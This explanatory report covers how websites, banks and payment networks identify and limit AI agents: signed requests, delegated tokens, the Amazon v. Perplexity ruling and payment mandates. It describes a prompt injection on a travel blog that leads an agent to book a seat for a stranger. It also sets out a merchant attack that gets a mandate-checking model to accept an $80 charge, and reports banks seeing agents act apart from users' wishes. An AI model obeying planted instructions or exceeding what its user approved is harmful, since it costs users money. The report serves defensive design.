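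Encryption stops outsiders from reading or altering the request in transit. The remaining risk comes from companies that handle the request after it is decrypted, such as a service that filters traffic for the airline, and from anyone who breaks into their records.

The one-time number limits reuse, but to enforce it a site must remember each number until the signature expires and share the list among all its servers. In June 2026 Meunier and Major still told agents to include the number. Their September version leaves that decision to each site, though Visa and Mastercard require the number.

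Patton (2025), a Cloudflare engineer, wrote to the HTTP standards group that the mechanism might not be secure enough for this use. Patton and a colleague proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copied signature would fail on any other connection. The September draft does not do this and works only on the request itself, which makes it easier to deploy on sites that sit behind other companies' servers.

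### The draft standard and the companies using it

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group on Web Bot Auth in October 2025. The IETF's charter for the group, *Web Bot Auth*, set April 2026 as the date for sending the main specifications to the IETF's steering group for approval. The working group did not adopt Meunier and Major's draft until 1 September 2026, according to the draft's history, the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). The draft can still change and will lapse on 5 March 2027 unless the group updates it.

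Companies have not waited for the final version:

- **OpenAI** signs the requests of the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN Security and the web host Vercel check the signatures automatically. An earlier version of the page from OpenAI told sites that at launch this browser could not sign in or pay. The current version encourages partner sites to let it through to their sign-in and checkout pages.
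- **Google** signs some requests from Google-Agent, the name its user-directed agents give. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises sites to continue checking names and addresses as well.
- **Shopify**, whose software runs online shops, checks signatures and has given unsigned bots its strictest rate limits since 30 May 2026, according to Shopify's *Bots and agents should identify themselves via Web Bot Auth* (2026).
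- **Amazon** supports the scheme in AgentCore Browser, a cloud browser for agents, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Agent The Web's New Visitor Just Got An Identity*.

These companies do not all use the same version. Google sends the Signature-Agent header in the form that the September draft requires, while OpenAI's instructions still show an older form. In June 2026 Cloudflare told operators in its guide that it accepted the older form and would reject the newer one. An operator that followed the latest draft could fail Cloudflare's check even with a valid key.

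Signing can be particularly hard for small operators. In *Third-party Web Bot Auth crawler receives immediate 429s from OCI*, a post on Shopify's developer forum, Whetstone (2026) describes a crawler that collects coffee prices and product details from Shopify stores. It signed its requests and sent them one at a time, several seconds apart. Shopify refused the crawler when it ran on Oracle's cloud, even after a pause of nearly 18 hours, but the same crawler read all 28 of its Shopify sources from a home connection.

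Whetstone had checked a captured signature against the published key and found it valid, but Shopify's staff replied that their system could not verify the signature in either case. The crawler got through from home because Shopify's defences treated the home connection more leniently, so access depended on the network address rather than the signature.

### What a valid signature does not establish

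Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request.

The IETF group's charter excludes authentication of the end user, so the airline cannot learn from the signature whether the traveller asked for a flight. The signature also does not always come from the company that designed the agent. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes signed agents as ones whose hosting or remote browsing platform signs their requests, and many developers may rent the same platform. The developer can add a second signature, which would show that both companies handled the request, but not that one had authorised the other to act.

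A published key does not prove that an operator behaves well, because anyone with a domain can publish one. CHEQ, which sells tools for assessing agents, warns that fraudsters can vouch for themselves this way. An operator with a bad reputation can also move to a new domain. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, since the scheme is for honest operators that want sites to recognise them.

Somebody else therefore has to judge the operator's conduct. Cloudflare gives "Verified" status only to bots that identify themselves reliably, send requests at a reasonable rate and obey a site's stated rules for bots, and it removes those that break its policy. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a standard card on which operators would state their identity, purpose and expected request rate, but operators would write the cards themselves.

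Someone who steals the private key can sign as the operator, and the draft has no way to cancel a key at once. The operator can delete the key from the directory, but each site will continue to accept it until the site next refreshes its stored copy of the directory. That can take a day if the operator uses the 24-hour setting in Meunier and Major's example. They suggest short-lived signatures as a faster remedy. These help against a thief who has copied a signature, but a thief who has the key can make new ones.

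A missing signature doesn't show that a visitor is hostile. Nearly all human visitors send unsigned requests because ordinary browsers do not use Web Bot Auth, and an agent working inside a user's own browser may do the same. Meunier and Major write that a site learns nothing about a sender from a missing signature, not even whether the sender is a person or a program.

### Can a voluntary scheme deal with those who stay silent?

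The obvious objection to Web Bot Auth is that a ticket fraudster will not sign requests. The IETF group accepts this limit, and its charter excludes techniques for distinguishing people from bots that do not identify themselves. Supporters can reply that when honest agents sign, a site can be stricter with unsigned requests. The draft does not endorse this use, stating that the standard neither requires a site to treat unsigned requests differently "nor gives it grounds to". Shopify nonetheless treats unsigned requests differently.

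The success of the strict approach depends on who is left in the unsigned group. Suppose the airline's one million sessions include 9,000 from legitimate agents and 1,000 from hostile ones, which never sign. The airline restricts any visitor that its behavioural detector flags, unless the visitor has a valid signature from an operator it trusts. If *s* is the share of legitimate agents that sign, *L* and *H* are the numbers of legitimate and hostile agent sessions, *P* is the number of human sessions, and *d* and *f* are the detection and false-positive rates as before, then the hostile share of the restricted sessions is

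*d* × *H* / (*d* × *H* + *d* × (1 − *s*) × *L* + *f* × *P*).

The table gives this share for two detectors with *d* at 99%. It also covers an interface that only software uses, where the airline can restrict everything unsigned without a detector.

| Legitimate agents that sign | Interface for software only | Ordinary page, 0.1% of people flagged | Ordinary page, 1% of people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
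| None | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| 50% | 18% | 15% | 6% |
| 90% | 53% | 34% | 8% |
| All | 100% | 50% | 9% |

On the software-only interface, most restricted sessions are hostile once *s* exceeds 1 − *H*/*L*, which is about 89% here. This threshold would fall if hostile agents were more common, reaching zero if they were as common as legitimate ones. On an ordinary page with a 1% false-positive rate, signing makes little difference because the airline restricts 9,900 people regardless of how many agents sign. Widespread signing helps there only if the detector very rarely mistakes people for agents.

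The signing rate is probably far below 90% among agents that act for individual users. Google signs only some of its requests, and CHEQ, which stands to gain from the scheme's shortcomings, says adoption is high among crawlers but immature among consumer agents. For now, the reply works best for interfaces built for software.

A limit on requests per minute slows a bot that copies a whole catalogue without affecting most people, who rarely load pages fast enough to reach it. It would not stop a fraudster who makes one booking with a stolen card. Refusals and puzzles affect the fraudster more, but they also block or delay every customer whom the detector has flagged by mistake.

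Shopify's bot detection has mistaken real shoppers for bots. In the summer of 2026, developers and merchants complained in the forum thread *Aggressive bot detection with 429 errors AJAX Cart API* that shoppers were getting errors and repeated requests to prove they were human. Shopify's staff said they had fixed a fault that had affected real customers across many stores, but had no complete solution for people who use VPNs, which route a connection through a shared address.

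In *Theme dev proxy intermittently returns 403 / "Verify your connection*, a developer reported that Shopify's own tool for designing stores had also been running into the new bot protection since the change in May. Shopify then released a version that signs its requests. The policy gave a legitimate program a reason to start signing, which is the effect that supporters of strictness want. Signing did not help stores that use their own Cloudflare account, where Cloudflare may block a testing tool before Shopify sees its signature, as the software company PowerMapper's *403 Forbidden or 429 Rate Limited in Shopify* explains.

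Nottingham reports that members of the IETF group disagree about giving sites this kind of control. Some fear that every bot will eventually have to authenticate, which would make it harder for new bots to get started. Others think the growth in bot traffic justifies finer control. Pressure to sign also gives hostile operators a reason to publish their own keys, so a site that relaxes its rules for every valid signature would soon admit their bots too.

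Shopify's shopping interface has a related signing scheme based on the same HTTP standard. Shopify's *Auth and rate limiting* sets out three levels of access for agents that use the interface. An anonymous agent can search the catalogue and fill a cart. A signed agent can also prepare a checkout, but completing the purchase requires an access token issued through Shopify that includes permission to do so.

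## What can a service enforce when an agent logs in as its user?

In October 2026, bank executives and other insiders told the news site Axios that large US banks were finding outside AI agents operating in customers' accounts. The agents had generally logged in with the customer's permission, using the customer's username and password, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Most banks forbid this and require customers to log in themselves. Signed requests would have shown the banks which company ran each agent, but not what the customer had asked it to do.

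### What the banks saw

Banks also tracked agents that contacted call centres and agents that appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. One executive told Mills that the bank struggled to distinguish one agent from another, or an agent that a customer had authorised from one that had gone rogue and got into the account.

This difficulty comes from relying on a password. When a customer types "move $2,000 to savings", the agent's operator receives that instruction, but the bank receives only a correct password and a request to transfer $2,000. The bank would receive the same thing if the customer had only asked how much to save and the agent had misunderstood, or if a thief had bought the password and set up an agent to use it. Misunderstandings could therefore explain why some of the agents seemed to act on their own.

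Financial firms also seem to have detected few outside agents so far. Morgan Stanley has begun blocking them, but told Axios that it had not observed rogue ones on its platforms. Richard Wurster, the chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, receives a daily count of blocked agents and said "it's not many", according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported that Schwab blocks Muse, an assistant that Meta launched in September, dozens of times a week. Schwab can count only the agents that it recognises.

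JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America and Schwab all said within a week that outside agents could not move customers' money. Hong (2026) reported in *‘You don’t want rogue agents'* that JPMorgan told Fortune it blocks any outside agent it detects using a customer's credentials. Most banks allow read-only access or are moving towards it. In this arrangement, often called open banking, a company such as Plaid passes balances and transactions from the bank to an app with the customer's consent. Muse can connect to accounts through Plaid, so a bank may let it read an account but not log in.

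Agents pose a real security risk to banks, but banks also have a commercial reason to keep them out, which gives them some reason to exaggerate the risk. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that US checking accounts pay 0.1% on average, while an agent could sweep spare cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. A customer with $10,000 sitting idle would then earn at least $330 a year instead of $10. The chief economist of the investment firm Apollo calculated that paying 3% on deposits that now earn nothing would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings.

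### Delegated access

An agent with a customer's bank password can do everything the customer can do online, including adding a payee or changing the address on the account. The customer can't limit the agent to part of the account or set an end date for its access. To revoke that access, the customer has to change the password, and the bank's records show only the customer's name.

Companies often don't give their own agents separate identities either. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and research, cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations do so. The rest run their agents on shared keys or employees' credentials.

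The alternative is delegated access. The service issues the agent a token, a piece of data that the agent presents instead of a password. A token can limit the agent to a narrow set of actions, expire on a set date and identify both the user and the agent. The user can revoke it without affecting anything else. The usual standard is OAuth 2.0, which already lets people connect a calendar or a budgeting app to an account without handing over the password.

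If the airline offered delegated access, the booking could go like this:

1. The agent's software opens a page on the airline's own site in the traveller's browser. The request identifies the agent and the permission it wants: one seat from Chicago to Denver next Friday, for at most $400 in total.
2. The traveller signs in on that page, so the password goes only to the airline.
3. The airline displays the request in plain words, and the traveller approves it.
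4. The airline sends a one-time code back to the agent's operator through the browser. The operator exchanges the code for a token, using its own credential to prove that it made the request. Someone who copied the code in transit couldn't use it without that credential.
5. The agent chooses a flight and sends the booking with the token attached.
6. The airline checks that the token is genuine and current, then compares the booking with the permission. It accepts a $390 fare. If the agent adds a $45 bag, the total is $435 and the airline refuses.
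7. The airline cancels the token once it has issued the ticket. The traveller can cancel it sooner from the account page.

The token would contain something like this:

| Part of the token | Value | What it lets the airline do |
|---|---|---|
| User | The traveller's account | Link the booking to the right customer |
| Agent | The operator's registered software | Block this agent without locking out the traveller |
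| Permission | One booking, Chicago to Denver, next Friday | Refuse a refund request or a change of address |
| Limit | $400 in total | Refuse the $435 booking |
| Expiry | Midnight tomorrow | Refuse an old copy |
| Token number | A random value | Cancel this permission and no other |

In step 3, an agent that works inside the traveller's own browser may be able to click "approve" itself, so the airline would do better to ask for approval on a device the agent does not control.

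Ordinary OAuth permissions are also much coarser than the one in the table. A typical one is a label such as "make bookings", with no place for a date or a price. The IETF published an extension in 2023 that lets a request include such details, but each service has to define which details it accepts and write the software to enforce them.

Enforcement is harder when agents pass work to other agents. If the traveller's agent hands the booking to another agent that specialises in airfares, the second agent's permission should be no wider than the first's, and the airline should be able to trace that permission back to the traveller. Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth handles one handover well, but that no deployed standard lets a service verify a longer chain.

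### Proposals for naming the agent

Before the banks complained, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) had proposed extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard that many "sign in with" buttons use. The design has one token for the user, another for the agent and a delegation token that connects the two and sets out what the agent may do.

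South and colleagues also propose translating a user's own words into structured access rules that people can inspect and audit. A traveller might write "something cheap, and not too early", which an airline's software can't enforce as written. The translation could be wrong, but the traveller could correct it before the agent starts work, and the airline would no longer depend on the agent to remember the traveller's limits.

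*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) focuses more on what outsiders can find out about the AI system itself. It proposes an ID for each running instance, such as a single chat session, much as each Boeing 747 has its own identity as well as a model name. The ID would link to information such as the system's safety certifications and whom to contact if it malfunctions. If the traveller's agent got stuck and sent the airline 5,000 booking requests in an hour, the token would identify the traveller, who may be asleep, and the ID would help the airline reach someone who could shut the agent down. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most worthwhile where a system can have large effects, for example by making payments or contacting people.

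An ID can't establish how an agent will behave because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, a model may respond to identical input in different ways. Operators can also run many copies of one agent, and a service can't be sure only one copy is using an ID unless that ID is tied to particular hardware.

NIST's work on agent identity is at an early stage. The project that Booth and colleagues proposed starts with agents inside companies. It has five focus areas but no implementation guidance, according to an April 2026 survey by Otsuka and colleagues. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also launched a broader AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. Meanwhile, companies are writing their own protocols. Meta and Sierra, which makes AI customer-service software, are developing Poppy, which covers how a personal agent identifies itself and gets the customer's permission. If each large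 operator writes its own protocol, an airline may have to support several incompatible ones.

### When a permitted agent is misled

Suppose the traveller's agent holds the $400 token and opens a travel blog while comparing fares. The page contains hidden instructions for any AI agent to enter a certain passenger's name on its next booking. The agent follows them and books a $380 seat from Chicago to Denver next Friday for a stranger.

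The airline finds nothing wrong because the operator's signature is valid, the token is genuine, and the permission covers the route, date and price. The airline can't see that the agent took the passenger's name from a blog.

A token that fixed the passenger's name would have defeated this attack, but the hidden text could still have steered the agent to a worse flight at $399. A wider token, for "managing bookings", would let the same text cancel the traveller's flight home. A narrower permission reduces the damage a misled agent can do, but it requires the traveller to know in advance what the agent will need, which is easy for one flight and much harder for a request like "plan me a weekend in Denver".

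Otsuka and colleagues call the missing ability semantic intent verification: checking that an action matches what the principal meant. They conclude that no current technology provides it and that engineering alone will not produce it. The operator could do a rough version by having a second model compare each booking with the traveller's original message. That would probably catch the stranger's name, but it might well miss the worse flight. The airline could not do this check unless somebody sent it the message.

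### Checks on the action itself

A service can also limit what happens inside an account, whoever is using it. Loosemore advises organisations to do this alongside checking the operator's signature and the user's permission. An agent that logs in as the customer presents neither, so only the limits on actions remain.

| Check | On the traveller's booking | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
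| Cap | The airline refuses any total above a limit that the traveller has saved | A bad flight at $399, or several purchases if the cap applies to each one separately |
| Fresh confirmation | The airline sends the passenger's name, flight and total to the traveller's phone and waits for a yes | An agent that can answer messages on the phone, or a traveller who approves without reading |
| Receipt | The airline emails the details with a link for objections | Any harm done before the traveller reads the email |
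| Undo | The airline lets the traveller cancel within a day | Anything irreversible, such as a leak of personal data |

An agent with the password could raise a $400 cap to $4,000 unless the airline asks for confirmation of that change too. It could also replace the phone number on the account, so the airline should confirm a new number through the old one. The airline has to write the confirmation message from its own record of the booking, because a misled agent could leave the stranger's name out of a summary it wrote.

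Reversing a booking often depends on the airline's goodwill. US rules give passengers the right to cancel without penalty within 24 hours of booking only if they book at least a week before departure, so someone who books on a Monday for that Friday has no such right.

A behavioural detector mistakenly flags some harmless visitors. A bank that asks for confirmation before sending money to a new payee interrupts only customers making such a payment, and it also stops many thieves with stolen passwords.

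Scalable Capital, a German bank, opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August 2026. Users had to approve trades, and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money, Hong reports. According to Albu, Bank of America thinks a person should approve any money leaving an account. PYMNTS found that consumers would also like an agent to ask before it completes a purchase.

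Too many confirmations would defeat the purpose of having an agent, though. A traveller who has to approve the fare, the seat and the bag separately may save little effort by using one. Similarly, Otsuka and colleagues think a proposed standard that would ask a person to consent in the middle of an agent's work cannot keep up with autonomous agents. Loosemore would require fresh confirmation only for actions that are unusual or irreversible.

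Limits on an agent's actions do little to protect the information it can read. Read-only access to a bank account is safer than a password because the agent cannot steal from the account directly. But a web page could still trick the agent into passing on balances, payees and a home address, and no bank can undo that disclosure.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon went to court to keep Perplexity's AI agent out of the Amazon store altogether. The agent, an optional Assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, can shop for the user, including inside the user's Amazon account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed to use the store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

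Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation and obtained information, causing at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

The district court focused on authorisation. The customers were entitled to use their own accounts and had asked the Assistant to use them, but Amazon had refused it access. On 9 March 2026 the court ruled that the customers' permission did not override Amazon's refusal, and it issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial, barring the Assistant from the store.

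On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, overturned the injunction. The decision depended on whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains. When a user gives the Assistant a task, it takes screenshots of the browser on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions on where to go next. The user's own browser makes every request to Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

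The judges read "access" to mean entering a computer system, and "whoever" to mean a person. They held that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user had accessed Amazon's computers with its help. In an earlier case, the same court had held Power Ventures liable because its own systems caused messages to be sent on Facebook. Perplexity's systems had done nothing like that to Amazon.

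Amazon's strongest point is that Perplexity's servers, not the user, worked out each step of the shopping trip. The court did not think that sending these instructions gave Perplexity enough control to count as access, according to the digital rights group EFF, which filed a brief on this point and welcomed the ruling. The judges were also concerned that, because the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, Amazon's broad reading could have made criminals of people who merely used an AI browser. They were not persuaded that Amazon would suffer serious harm, and they found its argument that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product weak.

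The ruling addressed only Amazon's likelihood of winning, and the case went back to the district court. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether a more autonomous agent, or one whose operator contacts the website directly, would change the result.

This last distinction could encourage developers worried about lawsuits to choose designs that services find harder to detect. The cloud browser in ChatGPT Work visits websites from OpenAI's computers and signs its requests, so websites can recognise it easily. Perplexity's Assistant works on the user's machine and is much harder to spot, yet under the court's reasoning OpenAI may run the greater legal risk.

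### Blocks and terms of service

The decision does not require Amazon to allow the Assistant. Amazon can still try to detect and block it, limit its speed or ask for confirmation at checkout. It can also enforce its terms of service, which the court expressly left intact. Ropes & Gray lists breach of contract, interference with property and unfair competition as possible claims.

Contract claims have worked where claims under the hacking law failed. The Ninth Circuit held that hiQ, a company that collected public LinkedIn profiles, was not accessing LinkedIn without authorisation. The district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. But hiQ had broken the agreement itself, whereas with Comet the customer accepted Amazon's terms for the account. Amazon's most direct claim may therefore be against the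 customer, whom it presumably does not want to sue.

US banks are using their terms to make customers responsible for what their AI agents do, without having to sue. Citi changed its online terms in November 2026 so that everything an outside agent does in an account counts as the customer's own act, even if someone hacks the agent, according to 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, a Korean news report. JPMorgan, PNC and other banks changed their terms too. Wells Fargo's customers have been responsible for their agents' mistakes since 24 November, Colliander (2026) reported in *Bankerna*, a Swedish article. Colliander also reported that several of the banks are building their own AI assistants.

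Such terms work without detection, but they discourage password sharing only among customers who know about them. They also put the losses from a hijacked agent on the customer, who is usually less able than the operator to prevent the hijacking.

It is not clear how far the terms will hold up. Under US law, banks must refund most transfers that a customer did not authorise. A person in the banking industry told Dunya News that a transaction doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer shared the password. That reading is fairly straightforward to apply when the agent makes a mistake, but less so when a thief takes over the agent, because the customer never gave the thief anything. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act also does not let a contract waive a customer's rights. According to Albu, officials think the law may need clarifying on how customers authorise autonomous systems and who is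 liable when something goes wrong. Bank of America says it will keep agents away from deposits while it works out who is liable for the payments they authorise.

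## What can banks and card networks check when an agent pays?

An agent can spend a customer's money without logging in to the customer's bank. It gives a shop a card number, or a substitute for one, and the bank that issued the card approves or declines the charge within seconds. Banks that block outside agents from customer accounts still receive these charges. An ordinary card payment does not show whether a person or a program chose the purchase, and Visa, Mastercard and Google have each designed a way to pass on more information about who or what made the choice.

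### Who sees the $400 flight

Suppose the traveller's agent has found a $390 fare to Denver and pays with the traveller's credit card. The airline sends the charge to its payment processor, the company that handles its card payments. The processor passes it to the card network, which passes it to the bank that issued the card. The bank's answer comes back by the same route.

| Party | What it normally sees | What it can refuse |
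|---|---|---|
| Agent operator | The traveller's message, the pages the agent read, the chosen fare | To let the agent go on to checkout |
| Airline | The passenger, the flight, the total, the connection | The order |
| Card network | The card number or its substitute, the merchant, the amount | A substitute number used outside its conditions |
| Issuing bank | The same charge, plus the traveller's balance and spending history | The charge |

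Suppose an operator sets a $400 limit on a flight that an agent will book. Only the operator knows about that limit. When the bank decides whether to approve the payment, it sees the airline and the amount but not the destination, so it can't tell a ticket to Denver from one to Dallas. Airlines often send itinerary details, but only later, with the settlement records.

A single-use card number with a $400 cap would block the $435 booking but not a $390 ticket to the wrong city. The bank might also refuse a legitimate purchase. Fraud systems treat a 3 a.m. purchase from a cloud server's address as suspicious, but such purchases are routine for agents, a payments executive told Daly (2026, *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*).

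### Visa's registered agents

In October 2025, Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol, which is meant mainly for merchants (Visa, 2025). An operator registers its agent with Visa, and Visa lists the agent's public key in a directory. The agent signs its requests using Web Bot Auth. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, merchants or their service providers check the signatures against Visa's registry of approved agents.

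Visa's version also labels the agent's purpose. The tag in the signature is agent-browser-auth when the agent is looking at products and agent-payer-auth when it is buying (Lohe and Allen). The airline could let every registered agent read its fares and require further checks for any agent that wants to pay.

The agent can also send signed data about the customer and the payment. The customer data indicates whether the traveller has an account with the airline or has dealt with it before. The payment data can include card details in the form the airline's checkout prefers. *Agentic commerce needs an identity layer*, a blog post by the identity-checking company Didit, describes both as linked to the signature that identifies the agent. This link should prevent a thief from copying card details from one request into another.

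A valid signature shows the airline that Visa has approved the agent. The protocol's value therefore depends on how carefully Visa vets operators, which its launch announcement does not explain. Lohe and Allen describe a planned Cloudflare setting that would let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard bypass a site's other bot defences. A fraudster with an account on a registered agent would then bypass them too.

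### Mastercard's tokens for agents

Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, also registers agents and uses signed requests with the same two tags. Its distinctive feature is a card token that works for only one agent.

A card token is a substitute card number that is valid only under set conditions. For phone wallets, the card network stores the real number and gives the phone a token, and the phone produces a one-time code for each payment. Someone who steals the token from a shop's records can't pay with it because they can't produce the next code.

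With Agent Pay, the payment works roughly like this:

1. The traveller adds a card to the agent service, and the issuing bank confirms that the traveller holds the card.
2. Mastercard issues a token for that card and that agent. The agent never receives the real card number.
3. At checkout the agent presents the token with a one-time code, and the airline forwards both much as it would an ordinary card number.
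4. Mastercard checks the code and the token's conditions, looks up the real card and sends the charge to the bank, marked as coming from an agent.
5. The bank approves or declines.

The bank therefore learns that an agent is paying and which one. The traveller can cancel the agent's token and keep the card. Visa's *From bot to buyer* also describes agents presenting tokenised card details.

A token does little to stop a registered agent from making a purchase the customer didn't want. If the travel blog's hidden instructions lead the agent to book the stranger's $380 seat, Mastercard sees a registered agent using its own token at an airline. Mastercard has a separate protocol, Verifiable Intent, for recording what the customer approved.

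### Google's mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals directly with the customer's approval. Google published it in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, has since taken over turning it into a standard.

AP2 records the approval in signed mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate, which shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which shows the card network, the merchant's processor and the credential provider how much it may spend. The credential provider is the company, such as a digital wallet provider, that supplies the card details.

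The customer approves mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that must not depend on a language model. AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so every party has to check mandates with ordinary code that gives the same answer each time.

If the traveller is present, the airline sends a signed copy of the final order, and the trusted surface shows the flight and the price. The traveller then approves one "closed" mandate for that exact order and another for its payment. If the traveller wants the agent to buy a ticket overnight, they approve "open" mandates in advance, which contain limits and the agent's public key. When the agent finds a flight, it signs the closed mandates with its own key, and the airline and the credential provider check them against the limits the traveller approved.

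Both closed mandates contain the same digest of the airline's signed order. If the airline raises the price after the traveller approves the order, the digest no longer matches. For the same reason, nobody can use the payment mandate for this flight to pay for a different order.

### A mandate for one flight

The traveller's open mandates could contain these limits, which AP2 defines in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* and AP2's *Payment Mandate*:

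| Mandate | Limit | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Merchants | The airline |
| Checkout | Items | One seat, on any of five listed flights |
| Payment | Amount | At most 40,000 US cents |
| Payment | Payee | The airline |
| Payment | Card | The one that the traveller chose |
| Payment | Reference | The digest of the open checkout mandate |
| Both | Agent's key | The traveller's shopping agent |
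| Both | Expiry | Midnight tomorrow |

AP2 can't express a limit such as "Chicago to Denver next Friday" because it identifies items by product number. Somebody has to turn the traveller's words into a list of flights, and any mistake in the list becomes part of the mandate.

Assuming that the airline gives each flight on each date its own number, and that everyone checks what AP2 tells them to, the agent's possible purchases turn out as follows:

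| Purchase | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A listed flight at $390 | Allowed | It meets every limit |
| The same flight plus a $45 bag, $435 in all | Blocked | It exceeds the amount, and the bag is not on the list |
| A listed flight at $350 plus a $45 bag, $395 in all | Blocked | The bag is not on the list |
| A $380 flight to Dallas | Blocked | The flight is not on the list |
| A listed flight from a different seller | Blocked | The seller is not on the list |
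| A listed flight at $399 when another costs $310 | Allowed | No limit requires the cheapest flight |
| A $360 fare that the airline has padded with a $30 fee | Allowed | The price of the listed item is below the maximum |
| A listed flight in a stranger's name | Allowed | The mandate does not mention the passenger |

In the third row, the payment side would accept $395, and only the airline's check of the items stops the purchase. A single-use card capped at $400 would have allowed the purchase. The traveller might have wanted the bag, but would have to approve a new mandate to get it.

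The airline normally doesn't need to see the payment mandate, so it need not learn that the traveller would pay up to $400. This protects the traveller, because an airline that knew the limit could raise a $310 fare to $399. But without seeing the limit, the airline can't check that the fare is within it and relies on the payment side to do so.

AP2 lets developers define further limits. A limit on the passenger's name would block the stranger's ticket, provided that the airline's software understood it.

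Even the existing limits can be set or read incorrectly. AP2 defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but the example in its documentation is 100.50, which looks like dollars. A developer who copied that style and wrote 400 to mean $400 would set a limit of $4. Software that read 40000, the correct value for $400, as dollars would allow a $40,000 booking.

### Security research on AP2

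Signatures protect a mandate from alteration, but early critics of AP2 worried that someone could use a genuine mandate twice or with the wrong merchant. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) found that AP2, before version 0.2, gave mandates signatures and expiry dates but did not require anyone to check whether a mandate had already been used. An agent that gets no response from an airline may try again, and one mandate could then buy two seats, which is a replay failure. AP2 also did not strictly tie a mandate to its intended merchant at the moment of payment, which matters when many merchants share one payment processor. The paper calls this a context-binding failure.

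Version 0.2 of AP2 addresses some of these problems. For example, it forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate unless it has a receipt showing that the previous one was rejected. However, this rule relies on the shopping agent to comply, and AP2 treats that agent as a potential attacker, so a cautious credential provider would keep its own record of used mandates.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) analyses version 0.2 and lists 48 threats. Each threat's score, from 0 to 10, is the average of a standard severity measure and a measure of how much using AI agents worsens the problem. Eight reached the "high" band, which starts at 7. Replay scored 6.3 with one agent and 6.7 with several, because several could use the same approval at once.

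The high-scoring threats mostly arise before anyone signs. In one demonstration, a user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50:

1. The agent's developer has loosened the instructions of the part that checks whether a proposed mandate matches the user's request. It now accepts a difference if the circumstances seem to justify it.
2. A malicious merchant's terms state that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom", and its price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming a payee.
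3. The agent drafts a mandate with an $80 maximum and no limit on who receives the money.
4. The user sees the higher figure, described as headroom, gets no warning, and approves it.
5. The merchant charges $80 for the camera.

Every signature in this example is valid. Aviv and colleagues recommend that ordinary code, rather than a language model, compare the mandate with the user's limit, and that the trusted surface show the exact maximum and flag when there is no payee limit. The user could still notice the $80, so the attack depends on people approving what their agent presents to them. At least some users probably would.

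Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2, so they built their own to attack. Their scores are also judgements that assume no further safeguards. The study is good evidence that the attacks are possible, but it can't show how often they would succeed against a real wallet or bank.

*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) found 14 flaws in Google's sample code for AP2 version 0.2. Three appear only in the Python version, and three are gaps in the specification itself, which no sample version corrects. One of those gaps is that AP2 defines payee limits but leaves them optional, as in the camera example. The researchers confirmed one flaw on a running server, which answered an unauthenticated client, and showed the rest from the code. Companies may well fix sample code before using it, but they can't be expected to fix the specification on their own.

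*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) models AP2 and three other schemes mathematically, focusing on relations that must hold throughout a purchase. An order, an approval and a receipt can each be valid but belong to different purchases. The paper also notes that published security work has concentrated on AP2 and x402, a protocol for paying in digital currency. The Visa and Mastercard schemes may therefore have fewer known flaws only because fewer researchers have examined them.

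### Know your agent

Banks must identify their customers under know-your-customer rules. In 2026, payment companies began to promote "know your agent" (KYA) checks, which would establish which agent is acting, who runs it and what its principal allowed it to do.

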